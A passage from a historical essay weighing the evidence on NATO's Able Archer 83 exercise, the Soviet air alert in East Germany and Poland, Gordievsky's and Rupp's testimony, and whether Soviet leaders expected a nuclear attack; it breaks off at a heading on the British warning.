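The Seventh Air Division's officers recorded the imaginary fighting. Planners discussed low-altitude attacks on the Kola Peninsula, sent B-52 bombers and fighters against airfields at Varna and Burgas in Bulgaria, and had F-111 bombers attack targets in Crimea. Orange raids destroyed some of the bombers and tankers at British airfields. Because Orange kept using chemical weapons, staff had to move from their war headquarters to an alternate one at Birkenfeld in West Germany, where they wore real helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. On 11 November, eight tanker aircraft in Britain "launched for survival", presumably on paper, to escape a nuclear attack.

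The two documents differ slightly on when the war went nuclear. The airmen divided the week into three days of "low spectrum" play followed by two days of "high spectrum" nuclear warfare, which would put the change on 10 November. In Pedlow's summary, Blue first used nuclear weapons on the morning of the 9th. The difference may be only in terminology, because a planning telegram of December 1982 used "low spectrum" for limited nuclear play while conventional operations continued, which would fit the first strike.

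### What was new in 1983

A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), gives the clearest list of what changed in the 1983 exercise. NATO had substantially revised its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters put more emphasis on messages to the units below them. In earlier years, NATO's imaginary forces had been at General Alert, the highest level, from the start. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness to General Alert one phase at a time. These messages did not change the readiness of any real forces, but to anyone listening, NATO could have appeared to be going on alert.

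NATO had given more than fifty officers a course in the new release procedures at Oberammergau in Bavaria from 17 to 21 October. It had some reason to practise, because during Wintex, another large exercise that March, its equipment had rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to NATO headquarters, and officers had warned of a possible lack of control over nuclear procedures. Jones cites no document connecting those failures with the new formats, though it would not be surprising if one existed.

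The opening phase of conventional fighting was also new, and it was the reason NATO invited the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, to send advisers. Nine of its officers went to five headquarters and simulated the work of B-52s and tankers. In NATO usage a "strike" normally meant a nuclear attack, but participants used the word for B-52 flights "numerous times", although they usually corrected themselves quickly. The after-action report called this a sensitive political issue. It warned that someone who heard such a remark on an insecure line might conclude that the B-52s were carrying out nuclear attacks. It also warned that a bigger team of advisers would add to the speculation.

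However, the exercise probably included less nuclear play than usual. The Supreme Allied Commander had decided beforehand to reduce the level of the nuclear exchange, and Pedlow writes that there was less of it than in previous years because the scenario started from a lower level of crisis. Hoffmann's September briefing had described a larger nuclear element, but Pedlow's account is the better guide because he had the files of the exercise as it took place.

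Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, remembered the exercise as unlike anything since the 1960s, while Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, remembered it as a standard exercise. The East German and Czechoslovak reports on earlier Able Archers support Weinberger, at least on its general form.

Claims that other parts of the exercise were new need more care. Jones lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers among the non-routine parts of Able Archer, but those flights, which took eight days, brought troops over for the earlier field exercises. He also includes the move to alternate headquarters. Pedlow lists this move among the things staff practised and does not suggest that they were doing it for the first time.

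The evidence for dummy warheads is even weaker. Somebody told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars "carrying realistic-looking dummy warheads". In *War Scare*, an exchange of letters between Jones and Barrass (2017), Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, pointed out that the board had given no date for this. In a memo included in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, recalled local tests in early November, at Ramstein and elsewhere, in which bases simulated readying combat aircraft. Those tests may be what the board had heard about, but nobody has shown that they were.

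Jones and Barrass also disagreed about whether troops were in the field. Jones cited an American master sergeant who remembered taking missiles to sites in the woods near Ulm, Schwäbisch Gmünd and Heilbronn. Barrass replied that this account was also undated, and that the missiles would have been old Pershing 1As, whose maximum range of 740 kilometres was too short to reach the Soviet Union. Pedlow acknowledged that there was "apparently some movement into the field". So a few units probably left their bases during the week, although Able Archer remained a command-post exercise.

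### Thatcher's diary and the starting date

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, did not take part in Able Archer 83, though the claim that she did still circulates. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets*, for instance, includes both her and Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, among the participants. Miles checked Thatcher's engagement diary and found that she spent two of the exercise's five days in Bonn for ordinary talks with Kohl, and also met the Canadian prime minister and the American deputy secretary of state in London.

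No other national leader took part either. McFarlane said later that he had worried about alarming the Soviets and had agreed with Weinberger to keep Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out. Miles accepts this account, but Weinberger remembered no such arrangement, and Pedlow writes that NATO had never planned to involve national leaders. McFarlane may have been remembering a different exercise or an unnecessary precaution.

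Writers have also given at least three wrong dates for the start of the exercise. The after-action report, Pedlow and the official history of the US Tactical Air Command all give 7 November, and there is no good reason to doubt them. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, gave 2 November, as did the British report of March 1984. Perroots remembered 3 November, and others give 4 November, when Orange invaded West Germany in the scenario.

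Barrass preferred to date the exercise from the 2nd because the Soviet General Staff put some of its forces on higher alert that day, although he knew that the nuclear-release part began on the 7th. His dating obscures the fact that the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise. The preliminary messages about alert levels may already have been sent by then, but no published source gives their dates.

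### What Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces did

The most detailed evidence about the alert became public in February 2021, when the State Department printed a transcript of Perroots's memo in its official history of American foreign policy. He had written the memo in January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Security Archive reported on 14 November 2025 that the department had republished the volume without the transcript, after a court of appeals upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo.

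The public therefore has a transcript of a memo in which Perroots summarised secret National Security Agency reports five years after they were sent. He got the exercise's start date wrong, but he quoted the titles of two reports and gave their transmission times to the minute, so he probably had the texts, or good notes of them, in front of him.

The first report went out at 21:00 Greenwich time on 4 November. According to Perroots's memo, the fighter-bomber divisions of the Soviet air force in East Germany had been on heightened alert since 19:00 on 2 November. They had orders to man their command posts round the clock with extra staff and to arm one squadron in each regiment, ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that this would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied equally to every regiment. Later writers often treat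 this estimate as a count of observed aircraft.

The order as Perroots described it did not mention nuclear weapons. A squadron at Neuruppin, north-west of Berlin, asked to fly without its protective jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. His analysts inferred that the aircraft were carrying a real war load, made up of weapons the crews had never loaded before. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not establish what kind of weapons they were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 did refer to the "readying of nuclear strike forces" by Soviet air units in Germany and Poland.

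The second report, dated 2 December 1983, concerned the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had put all its units on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had not known this when he advised in early November against raising American readiness in response.

The advisory board collected further reports in 1990. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) sets out those that censors cleared for release. The table covers the military steps but not the telegram that KGB headquarters reportedly sent its stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases.

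| Reported step | Source and date | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter-bombers in East Germany on alert from 2 November, some of them armed | National Security Agency report of 4 November 1983, in Perroots's memo of 1989 | Firm. CIA officials and the advisory board accepted the alert; the number of aircraft is an estimate |
| 4th Air Army on alert, with nuclear preparations | National Security Agency report of 2 December 1983, in the same memo | Firm for the alert. The nuclear preparations depend mainly on one secret source |
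| Halt to military flights | Perroots, 1989, from 2 November; the advisory board, 1990, from 4 to 10 November | Fairly firm, but the starting date is uncertain |
| Fully armed fighters on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany | Overhead photographs of about 9 November 1983, in Perroots's memo | Firm for that one base |
| More than 36 reconnaissance flights over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents seas | The advisory board, 1990, quoted by Jones and colleagues | Fairly firm, since NATO could track such flights |
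| Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them | The advisory board, 1990, quoted by Jones and colleagues | Uncertain. The underlying evidence is not public |
| Some long-range missile units raised their alert level and held launch drills | Interview of 2007, cited by Miles | Plausible but late; CIA officials knew of no such alert |
| Alert across all Soviet forces | The advisory board, 1990, in a partly censored passage | Doubtful |

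The halt to flights was difficult to notice at the time because each quiet day had an innocent explanation. It began after dark on a Wednesday, by Perroots's account, and two days without flying led into a weekend and then the holiday of 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt until a week after it began.

The press has sometimes stretched this evidence. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that air traffic in the Soviet Union was suspended during the exercise. Perroots wrote only of Soviet air force units facing central Europe, and the board's exception for intelligence flights also suggests that the board meant military flights. The Week also reports an alert of Warsaw Pact air defence brigades. This would fit the photographs of armed fighters, but the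 extent of the alert is unclear.

The same article says Soviet forces raised their readiness "force-wide", which goes further than present evidence supports. CIA officials who replied to Perroots in 1989 wrote that no Soviet strategic forces other than the air units in Poland and East Germany had adopted such a posture. Miles notes that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then the first deputy chief of the General Staff, also denied that there had been a general alert. Akhromeyev had reasons to play the episode down, but the CIA officials had just called the air alert "worrisome" and do not seem to have been hiding a wider one.

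The missile drills matter less. According to Miles, the units never came near readiness for war, and their officers were told that the risk of attack was higher because of the holiday. American intelligence could have missed drills of that kind, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict.

Several of the board's items are still censored. One ends with a visible phrase about 30-minute readiness and "assigning priority targets", which Jones and colleagues interpreted in 2015 as a likely sign of nuclear preparations. The phrase closely resembles the order to the fighter-bombers in East Germany, which became public in 2021. At least some of the censored material may therefore already be public in Perroots's memo.

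### When the alert ended

Miles writes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day Blue first used nuclear weapons in the exercise. His sources include Barrass's work and a 2007 interview with General Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. According to The Week, the raised readiness ended when Able Archer did, which would mean 11 November. The CIA officials who answered Perroots wrote only that the air forces returned to normal "several days later", which fits either date.

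The American reports point towards the later date. The *Editorial Note* includes the title of the December 1983 report, which calls the 4th Air Army's alert a reaction to Able Archer and ends with the dates 2 to 11 November. If those are the dates of the alert, it lasted until the 11th. But they may be dates mistakenly given for the exercise, an error British officials also made. The photographs of armed fighters are from about 9 November, which is too close to help much. The halt to flights is better evidence. If it lasted until 10 November, as the advisory board found, Soviet air units had not resumed normal operations on the 9th.

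Different forces may have stood down at different times. Esin had served in the missile forces, so he may have been remembering a different alert from the one American intelligence saw at the airfields. For the air units in East Germany and Poland, 10 or 11 November seems more likely than the 9th, but the Soviet order that ended the alert has never become public.

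## Did Soviet leaders believe an attack was coming?

A commander can put his aircraft on alert because he expects an attack, because he thinks one is just possible, or because he wants the other side to see that he is ready. The Soviet air alert of November 1983 therefore does not settle what anyone in Moscow believed. Much of the argument about Able Archer comes from treating four different claims as one:

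- Soviet leaders and citizens feared in the early 1980s that there might be a war with the United States.
- Able Archer alarmed some Soviet military commanders.
- Leaders in the Kremlin believed that week that a NATO attack was imminent.
- The Soviet Union was ready to pre-empt, and might have done so.

Plenty of evidence shows that people in the Soviet Union feared war, but it only slightly supports the claim that Andropov thought one was about to start, because people can fear war for years without believing that one is imminent.

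### Gordievsky's telegram

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, was the first to connect Able Archer with a Soviet fear of attack, and most later accounts depend on him. Miles traces the story through four versions. It first appeared in 1988 in *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors by the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd. He wrote, without citations, that the Kremlin had "pressed what came close to a panic button". Gordievsky then told the story in two books with the historian Christopher Andrew and in a 1995 memoir. All four versions rely on Gordievsky's memory, so historians who cite several of them are not citing independent sources.

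In the 1990 version, Gordievsky recalled that KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which) about an alert at American bases. Headquarters gave as one possible explanation that the countdown to a first strike had begun under cover of Able Archer. There was no alert, but American bases had tightened their security after a bombing in Beirut killed 241 US servicemen on 23 October, and Colom Piella thinks Soviet observers had probably noticed this. So even if Gordievsky remembered the telegram correctly, headquarters was only raising the possibility of a first strike and asking its officers to find out more.

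Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers serving in Washington at the time do not recall seeing it. Gordievsky and Andrew did publish a cable that headquarters sent to London on 5 November, two days before the exercise began. It lists signs of attack that an officer in Britain might notice, such as troop mobilisation, alerts at bases, changes in communications and the issue of protective equipment against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Colom Piella accepts the cable as genuine but notes that it contains neither the name Able Archer nor any request for special vigilance that week. It begins as a reply to a request from London, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

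Sceptics have suggested several explanations for the missing telegram. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian whose 2013 essay calls the episode a "non-crisis", thinks that KGB agents passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread the result. This is plausible, since Gordievsky wrote that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. But Kramer's explanation does not account for why Gordievsky remembered the telegram as urgent. Colom Piella adds that headquarters may only have wanted confirmation that the exercise was running normally, or that Gordievsky may have exaggerated with his defection in mind. In 1991, Marshal Akhromeyev of the General Staff called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications" and said that the General Staff would hardly have shared its secrets with a KGB man bound for a Western embassy.

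Akhromeyev had no reason to be fair to Gordievsky, who had spied for Britain, and later documents have supported Gordievsky on other points. The National Security Archive (2018) published Andropov's speech of May 1981 from KGB files in Ukraine. It confirmed that he had told his officers, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the room, not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He had used almost the same words in March. But in the May speech he mentioned neither the name RYAN nor the cooperation between the KGB and the GRU that Gordievsky and Andrew described.

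Gordievsky therefore seems to have been a good witness, apart from some details, to what passed through the London station, but he had no access to the General Staff or the Politburo and so was a poor witness to what they thought. KGB headquarters probably did send a worried message that week, but intelligence services routinely ask their officers about rumoured alerts. Gordievsky's own later judgement was also milder than the accounts based on his testimony. In Ben Macintyre's 2018 biography, which Miles quotes, Gordievsky described the exercise as a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

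### Ustinov's warning

Eight days after the exercise ended, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". He said the manoeuvres that had just finished involved 300,000 people, from Norway to Turkey. The National Security Archive treats Ustinov's statement as a public admission of alarm by a Politburo member, and it is the best evidence on the Soviet side that does not depend on Gordievsky.

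That reading has some problems. Ustinov was writing about exercises "in recent years", and the one he named was the whole Autumn Forge series. He went on to call for better-prepared and better-equipped Soviet forces, as defence ministers generally do. He was also writing for the world's press, three days before the West German parliament voted to accept the new American missiles. An article saying that NATO's manoeuvres looked like aggression would have been useful to him whether or not they had frightened him.

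The General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*, repeated the minister's warning in February 1984. Propaganda is a less likely motive there because the journal was confidential. Its article on NATO's 1983 exercises discussed Able Archer by name. It also said that some exercises had been so large and realistic that it was hard to tell training from preparation for a large-scale attack, an opinion it attributed to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suspects that this attribution gave a Soviet analyst cover to criticise his own side. That may be so, but the article opens with the minister's words, so it hardly confirms them independently. It is good evidence that Soviet staff officers studied the exercise closely and saw a problem in principle, but much weaker evidence that any of them had in November mistaken the exercise for attack preparations.

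Ustinov had also talked about a first strike in private. In October 1983 he told the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers in Berlin that the new American missiles were meant for a first strike, specifically a "decapitation strike". He may have believed this, or he may have wanted the allies to accept Soviet missiles on their territory in response. Either way, the danger he described would begin only when the American missiles arrived, and no Pershing II was operational until December. Gordon Barrass argues in *War Scare* that the General Staff expected a real surprise attack to open with Pershing IIs, so an exercise held before any were in West Germany would not have looked like the start of one.

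Nate Jones, who has done more than anyone to get the American documents released, has varied in how strongly he argues that the Soviet scare was real. When he posted his first large collection in 2013, he wrote that the evidence suggested the Soviet Union had been both blustering and sincerely worried. In his 2016 book he wrote that the Soviets were "actively preparing" for a surprise attack by the West, and in a 2017 article that they "mistook a NATO war game for the prelude to an actual attack". Yet the National Security Archive, where he worked, conceded in its 2018 collection that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and argued instead that there was a broader danger of war through miscalculation. The 2013 and 2018 claims are much easier to defend than those from 2016 and 2017.

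### Was RYAN working?

According to the usual account, RYAN turned Soviet anxiety into a crisis. Frightened leaders demanded signs of attack, officers abroad supplied them, and the reports frightened the leaders further. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" of this kind. Critics reply that RYAN, as it existed in 1983, could not have produced such a cycle.

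Miles calls RYAN "little more than a fledgling research and development project" at the time. It belonged to a KGB research institute rather than an operational department. Until early 1985 officials usually referred to it as the RYAN "problem", something to investigate, rather than as an operation. Even people who might have been expected to promote it had little faith in it. Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the party's International Department, noted in 1985 that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought his government should be just as wary of any system Soviet scientists devised. Gordievsky also said later that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously, which is hard to reconcile with his account of its effects.

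Colom Piella goes further, arguing that RYAN became operational only in 1984, when the KGB created a division for it and finished a catalogue, and that it may never have worked fully. He reasons that because RYAN was not running during Able Archer, it could not have reported an attack, and so there was no nuclear crisis.

The warning system was "operational" in November 1983 only in the sense that officers were already collecting signs of tension. London had received its tasks in February, and by October some officers abroad had orders to report every two weeks. The computer system, the weighting of indicators and the division that was to judge them did not yet exist. Collecting reports before anyone had settled how to assess them could have been worse than having a finished system, if the raw reports had gone straight to nervous superiors.

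Nobody has produced a RYAN report from the week of Able Archer, or a record of a Soviet leader reading one. When the KGB's experts explained the programme to the Stasi in August 1984, they discussed at length how misleading indicators might deceive them, but the East German note of the meeting contains no mention of Able Archer. If RYAN had brought the Soviet Union close to war nine months earlier, somebody would probably have mentioned it, at least as an example. Colom Piella admits that he cannot explain why deception came up when it did. He has also found no exchange between the two services about RYAN from November 1983 until that meeting, though the files are incomplete.

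However, his conclusion that there was no crisis does not follow from his claim that RYAN was not operational. The GRU watched NATO's forces through its own channels, and Soviet air units went on alert without relying on a catalogue of indicators. He concedes that nobody has satisfactorily explained some of the military movements. His evidence is strong against the idea that RYAN caused a panic, but it does not settle whether something else did.

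### What East Germans, Czechoslovaks and Rainer Rupp reported

Since the Soviet military and KGB archives are mostly closed, historians have turned to the files of Moscow's allies. The East German army knew the exercise script in detail. One overview, which Miles quotes, said the rehearsed escalation to nuclear war was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The document's title refers to that spring's Wintex exercise, but Miles explains in a footnote that Warsaw Pact analysts discussed the two exercises together. Colom Piella cites nearly the same sentence from the East German army's daily intelligence reports, dated 7 November 1983. This is better evidence because it shows what analysts thought on the day Able Archer began, before they knew how the week would end.

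The Czochoslovak military intelligence report was written in 1984, after the exercise. It gave Able Archer little more than a page and listed three aims: to practise political consultation on nuclear weapons, to test the readiness of the whole chain of command, and to test the command posts that would launch the missiles. Miles considers the brevity significant, and it does suggest that Czechoslovak officers had not experienced what they considered a crisis.

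The allies' calm is relevant to Soviet beliefs because East Germany would have been the battlefield. If the Soviet General Staff had expected a NATO attack within days, it would have had a strong reason to ready the East German army, and some trace of that would probably survive. But Moscow did not tell its allies everything, and the secret services often distrusted each other. The surviving files are also a biased sample. Vojtech Mastny, a historian of the Warsaw Pact and himself a sceptic about the war scare, has pointed out that Stasi officers shredded many papers in late 1989 but spared those that made them look competent or peace-loving. They would have spared a file that showed an East German analyst staying calm for the same reason.

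The same caution applies to Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels. Rupp, who had access to secret documents, reported that there was "no indication that NATO was preparing for war". He has also said that he received an urgent message on 9 November asking whether NATO was about to attack, and that his answer helped to save the world. Such a message would mean that somebody in the East was worried enough to ask in the middle of the exercise, but Colom Piella finds no evidence that it existed.

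Rupp's accounts of Soviet feeling vary as well. Barrass used an interview with him as evidence that there was no panic in Moscow. Jones replied, in *War Scare*, that in the same interview Rupp recalled hearing that "the Russians are really scared", and that by 2015 he was saying they had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass advised treating this with scepticism, which seems right. Rupp is a good source on NATO's intentions because he could see its papers. But he is a weak source on Soviet beliefs, since he knew about Moscow only at second hand and, as a spy, has an obvious interest in being credited with preventing a nuclear war.

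Soviet monitors also had a more direct way to check whether an attack was coming. Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev on the General Staff, said that they listened to a signal NATO sent every hour to verify its nuclear-release circuits, and believed they would recognise a real release order. Kryuchkov gave a similar account for the KGB. This counts against the claim in some older literature that new NATO codes had left the Soviets blind and panicking. The monitors may have been overconfident, particularly as NATO had just changed its message formats, but even misplaced confidence is evidence of what they believed.

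### The Politburo and the hospital

The Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise, and discussed domestic business such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. On 24 November it mainly discussed the economy. It also considered the risk that East Germany's leaders would resent better Soviet relations with West Germany, and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace as the Korean airliner had. Miles, who takes these details from Kramer, says that such decisions do not look like those of men who had just expected a nuclear attack. The decision about aircraft is particularly hard to reconcile with panic, since frightened leaders rarely restrain their air defences.

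Andropov was in hospital, though, and the National Security Archive argues that the important discussions took place at his bedside. It cites a biography by the historian Roy Medvedev, which describes Andropov summoning advisers, generals and Politburo members to his sickbed. In the same book, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, calls him "fully engaged" in the country's defence. If so, what the minutes leave out would be weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

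Miles has three answers. A member of Andropov's security detail said there were no emergency visits. When the Korean airliner went down, the Politburo held an emergency meeting under Konstantin Chernenko without Andropov, so it could have done the same in November. Most of the officials who might have gone to the hospital later denied that there was a scare.

The last of these answers has several weaknesses. Andropov died in February 1984 and Ustinov that December, so neither left an account. Many of the men who later gave interviews were deputies, aides or specialists who would have heard of a meeting at Andropov's bedside only if someone had told them. The airliner is also an imperfect comparison, because it was world news within a day and the Politburo had to decide what to say in public, whereas a few leaders could have dealt quietly with a military alarm. The few men who could authorise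 a launch also did not need a formal meeting.

The bedside theory explains why evidence might be missing, but it is not itself evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on the Politburo and close to Andropov, said that Able Archer never came to his attention. A few leaders might have worried without telling him, but it is harder to believe that they expected an attack at any moment and kept that from him and the rest of the Politburo, during that week and afterward.

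### What the officers remembered

Former Soviet officials discussed 1983 in at least three sets of interviews: with the journalist Don Oberdorfer in 1990, with a Pentagon contractor in the years around the Soviet collapse, and with a British television company in 2007. Miles and the National Security Archive both draw on these interviews, often citing the same people, but reach opposite conclusions.

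| Official | Post in 1983 | What he recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergei Akhromeyev | First deputy chief of the General Staff | Thought the United States might start a war, but felt no immediate threat. Did not remember Able Archer by name |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on nuclear doctrine | "Frightening situations" in a period of great tension, but nobody expected a strike |
| Gelii Batenin | General Staff officer under Akhromeyev | The tensest time since 1962, but no personal fear of imminent war |
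| Viktor Esin | Missile forces officer responsible for SS-20s | A combat alert, with reports on the exercise every six to eight hours. Less tense than 1962 |
| Georgii Kornienko | First deputy foreign minister | The exercise never came to his attention |
| Anatolii Chernyaev | Analyst in the party's International Department | No real fear of a nuclear attack |
| Vladlen Smirnoff | Deputy head of intelligence, Northern Fleet | "Just a typical exercise" |

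Some of the disagreement comes from selective quotation, since either side could cite an officer who thought an attack very unlikely but prepared for one anyway. Miles quotes Esin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not really planning a nuclear strike. In the fuller version published by the National Security Archive, Esin immediately added that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. He also said, with a high degree of confidence, that Ogarkov was in the armed forces' protected command post at the climax of the exercise.

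Miles and the National Security Archive cite the memoirs of Anatolii Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, for different points. Miles cites Dobrynin's view that Soviet leaders never envisaged an American surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, and that only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to a military clash. The Archive cites a passage in which Dobrynin wrote that none of the Soviet leaders he had served believed an attack could come at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov. Andropov had told him privately that Reagan was unpredictable and that "you should expect anything from him". Dobrynin thus seems to have held that the leadership as a whole did not expect an attack, but that Andropov, who led the country, may have been more frightened than the rest.

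Kornienko said he had not heard of Able Archer. But according to the journalist Marc Ambinder, whose book the National Security Archive cites, Kornienko once showed a Foreign Ministry colleague, Sergei Tarasenko, a KGB paper with information that the United States had prepared for a first strike and could destroy the Soviet command centres. The two accounts do not contradict each other, and they suggest that a Soviet official could know nothing of the exercise and still have read alarming reports about an American attack.

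These recollections may be unreliable in some respects. Retired officers may not like to admit that they were afraid or had misread an exercise, and events had proved the calm ones right. An officer who had known the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge might also not have recognised the name "Able Archer" when an interviewer used it. But the witnesses were not hiding the tension of the period. Several described it vividly, and Danilevich readily blamed the KGB for exaggerating what it did not understand. Over some 17 years, men with different jobs told different interviewers that the period was dangerous and that they had not expected an attack that week. That agreement carries real weight, though a single denial would be easy to dismiss.

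The memoirs provide similar but weaker evidence. Miles lists about thirty Russian memoirs, biographies and other works that do not mention Able Archer, and says that Russian writers consistently treat the downing of the airliner as the most dangerous moment of the decade. Someone who had believed that nuclear war was hours away would probably have written about it. But most of these writers would not have known about an alarm confined to the General Staff, and officers still bound by secrecy could not have described one. Their silence is therefore evidence against a panic across the leadership, but only weak evidence against worry among a few generals.

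### What the archives can settle

Miles observes that historians who use Eastern European archives tend to find less danger in November 1983 than those who rely on American ones. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, took this as a warning that although American analysts could record Soviet aircraft movements, their opinions about why the aircraft moved are not evidence of Soviet thinking, even when a high-level board holds them. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but the better American evidence consists of intercepted reports of what Soviet forces did, which remain useful regardless of how the analysts interpreted them.

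Torigian also doubts that Able Archer can teach much about the stability of deterrence. If Warsaw Pact analysts recognised a familiar annual exercise, then Miles's account does not show that nuclear-armed states are unlikely to stumble into war, because the exercise never tested how Soviet leaders would have responded to a warning they believed. Torigian argues that judging the danger means asking both how tense the situation already was and how provocative the exercise was. He suggests that the satellite false alarm of 26 September may have been the better test, because the warning system did report missiles. Miles also uses that incident as evidence. The General Staff accepted the duty officer's judgement that the alarm was false, which Miles thinks would have been unlikely if its officers had been constantly expecting an attack.

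Len Scott, a British historian of intelligence, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks Soviet anxieties were far from irrational because they reflected real trends in nuclear technology and strategy, such as American plans to target the Soviet leadership. But he is cautious about the testimony behind the dramatic version of events. Colom Piella cites him as saying that Gordievsky would not have seen the military indicators and that nothing corroborates the urgent message to Rupp. Scott's position has the advantage of allowing that Soviet leaders were worried without being paranoid.

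More documents could change the answer. Many Soviet military and KGB papers from 1983 are closed, as is at least one British intelligence assessment, and the 2025 edition of the State Department's volume lacks Perroots's memo. Colom Piella thinks the former Soviet republics may hold copies of relevant files, and the speeches found in Ukraine suggest he is right. Jones expects further releases to make the week look more dangerous, but Barrass, who had seen classified British assessments, doubts they will.

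### How well each claim holds up

The evidence is strongest for a general fear of war. KGB officers wrote down the audience's questions after public talks in Ukraine, and people from five places asked whether a third world war was a real possibility. When the airliner went down, some Ukrainians compared the situation with 1939 to 1941. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the party's Central Committee, recalled that his department considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

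The government created some of this fear itself. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argues that Soviet leaders deliberately created much of the atmosphere to build opposition to the new American missiles, and quotes Andropov's foreign policy aide Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov as saying "we scared our own people." Public fear is therefore poor evidence of what the leaders believed. But Andropov also expressed worry in private. In January 1983 he told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the man at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict", and that the Americans had once fired rockets at flocks of geese. Here he feared an accident that could start a war, which is different from expecting Reagan to order an attack.

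The claim that Able Archer alarmed some commanders is well supported, in the sense that they took precautions. The alert in East Germany and Poland was not simply the work of nervous local officers, since the head of the Soviet air forces ordered part of it. Miles reads it as normal counter-signalling during a big NATO exercise. That may explain a show of readiness, but it fits less well with secret preparations to use nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is Esin's, that commanders thought they were watching an exercise but were not certain enough to go without precautions. Nobody has shown that any of them believed an attack had begun.

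Little evidence supports the claim that Kremlin leaders believed an attack was imminent. The claim depends on Gordievsky's missing telegram, Rupp's shifting recollections and a generous reading of Ustinov's article. The Politburo's agenda, the calm allied reports, the monitors' confidence and the denials of officers who were otherwise candid about their fears all count against it. Andropov or Ustinov may have been privately alarmed, and the records that could rule this out are closed, but the claim is probably wrong.

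Soviet insiders disagreed about whether their plans called for pre-emption. Viktor Surikov, who had spent thirty years on missile design and analysis, thought the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis. Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, said the plan was to launch once an enemy attack was under way. General Valentin Varennikov wrote that in the exercise Zapad-83 Soviet forces had practised a pre-emptive strike after learning of an enemy decision to attack. He called this the first time since the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with earlier exercises in which Soviet forces did much the same. The Soviet military had clearly considered and rehearsed pre-emption.

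According to the President's advisory board, as quoted by the National Security Archive, some Soviet forces seemed to be "preparing to pre-empt or counterattack" during Able Archer. These are very different decisions, but an armed aircraft on 30 minutes' notice looks the same in either case. No document or witness account shows Soviet leaders considering striking first that week. If they had come to believe that NATO was about to attack, they already had the plans and some of the aircraft to do so.

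## How did Western intelligence read the Soviet alert?

American and British analysts had to judge Soviet fears within months, without the memoirs, interviews and East German files that historians now argue over. They had to use a list of what Soviet forces and spies had done to infer what a few men in Moscow intended. The officers working on RYAN had the same problem when they tried to infer American intentions from the cars outside the White House.

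On 14 November 1983, three days after Able Archer ended, the Pentagon and the CIA finished a joint assessment of American and Soviet nuclear forces, which the National Security Archive (2013) later published. In it, they admitted that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was imminent, and that they had implicitly assumed Soviet assessments were similar to American ones.

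In December CIA analysts concluded that Moscow did not seem to expect a military confrontation soon. They thought Soviet leaders were playing up the danger of war to stop the new missiles and divide the Western alliance. They believed the leaders' real worry was the balance of power five to ten years ahead. Yet the same analysts passed on a visitor's report that Andropov had written to every party organisation in October that the fatherland was truly in danger. By then American officials were used to treating Soviet nuclear complaints as propaganda. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* traces this habit through the papers of the time.

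### The British warning

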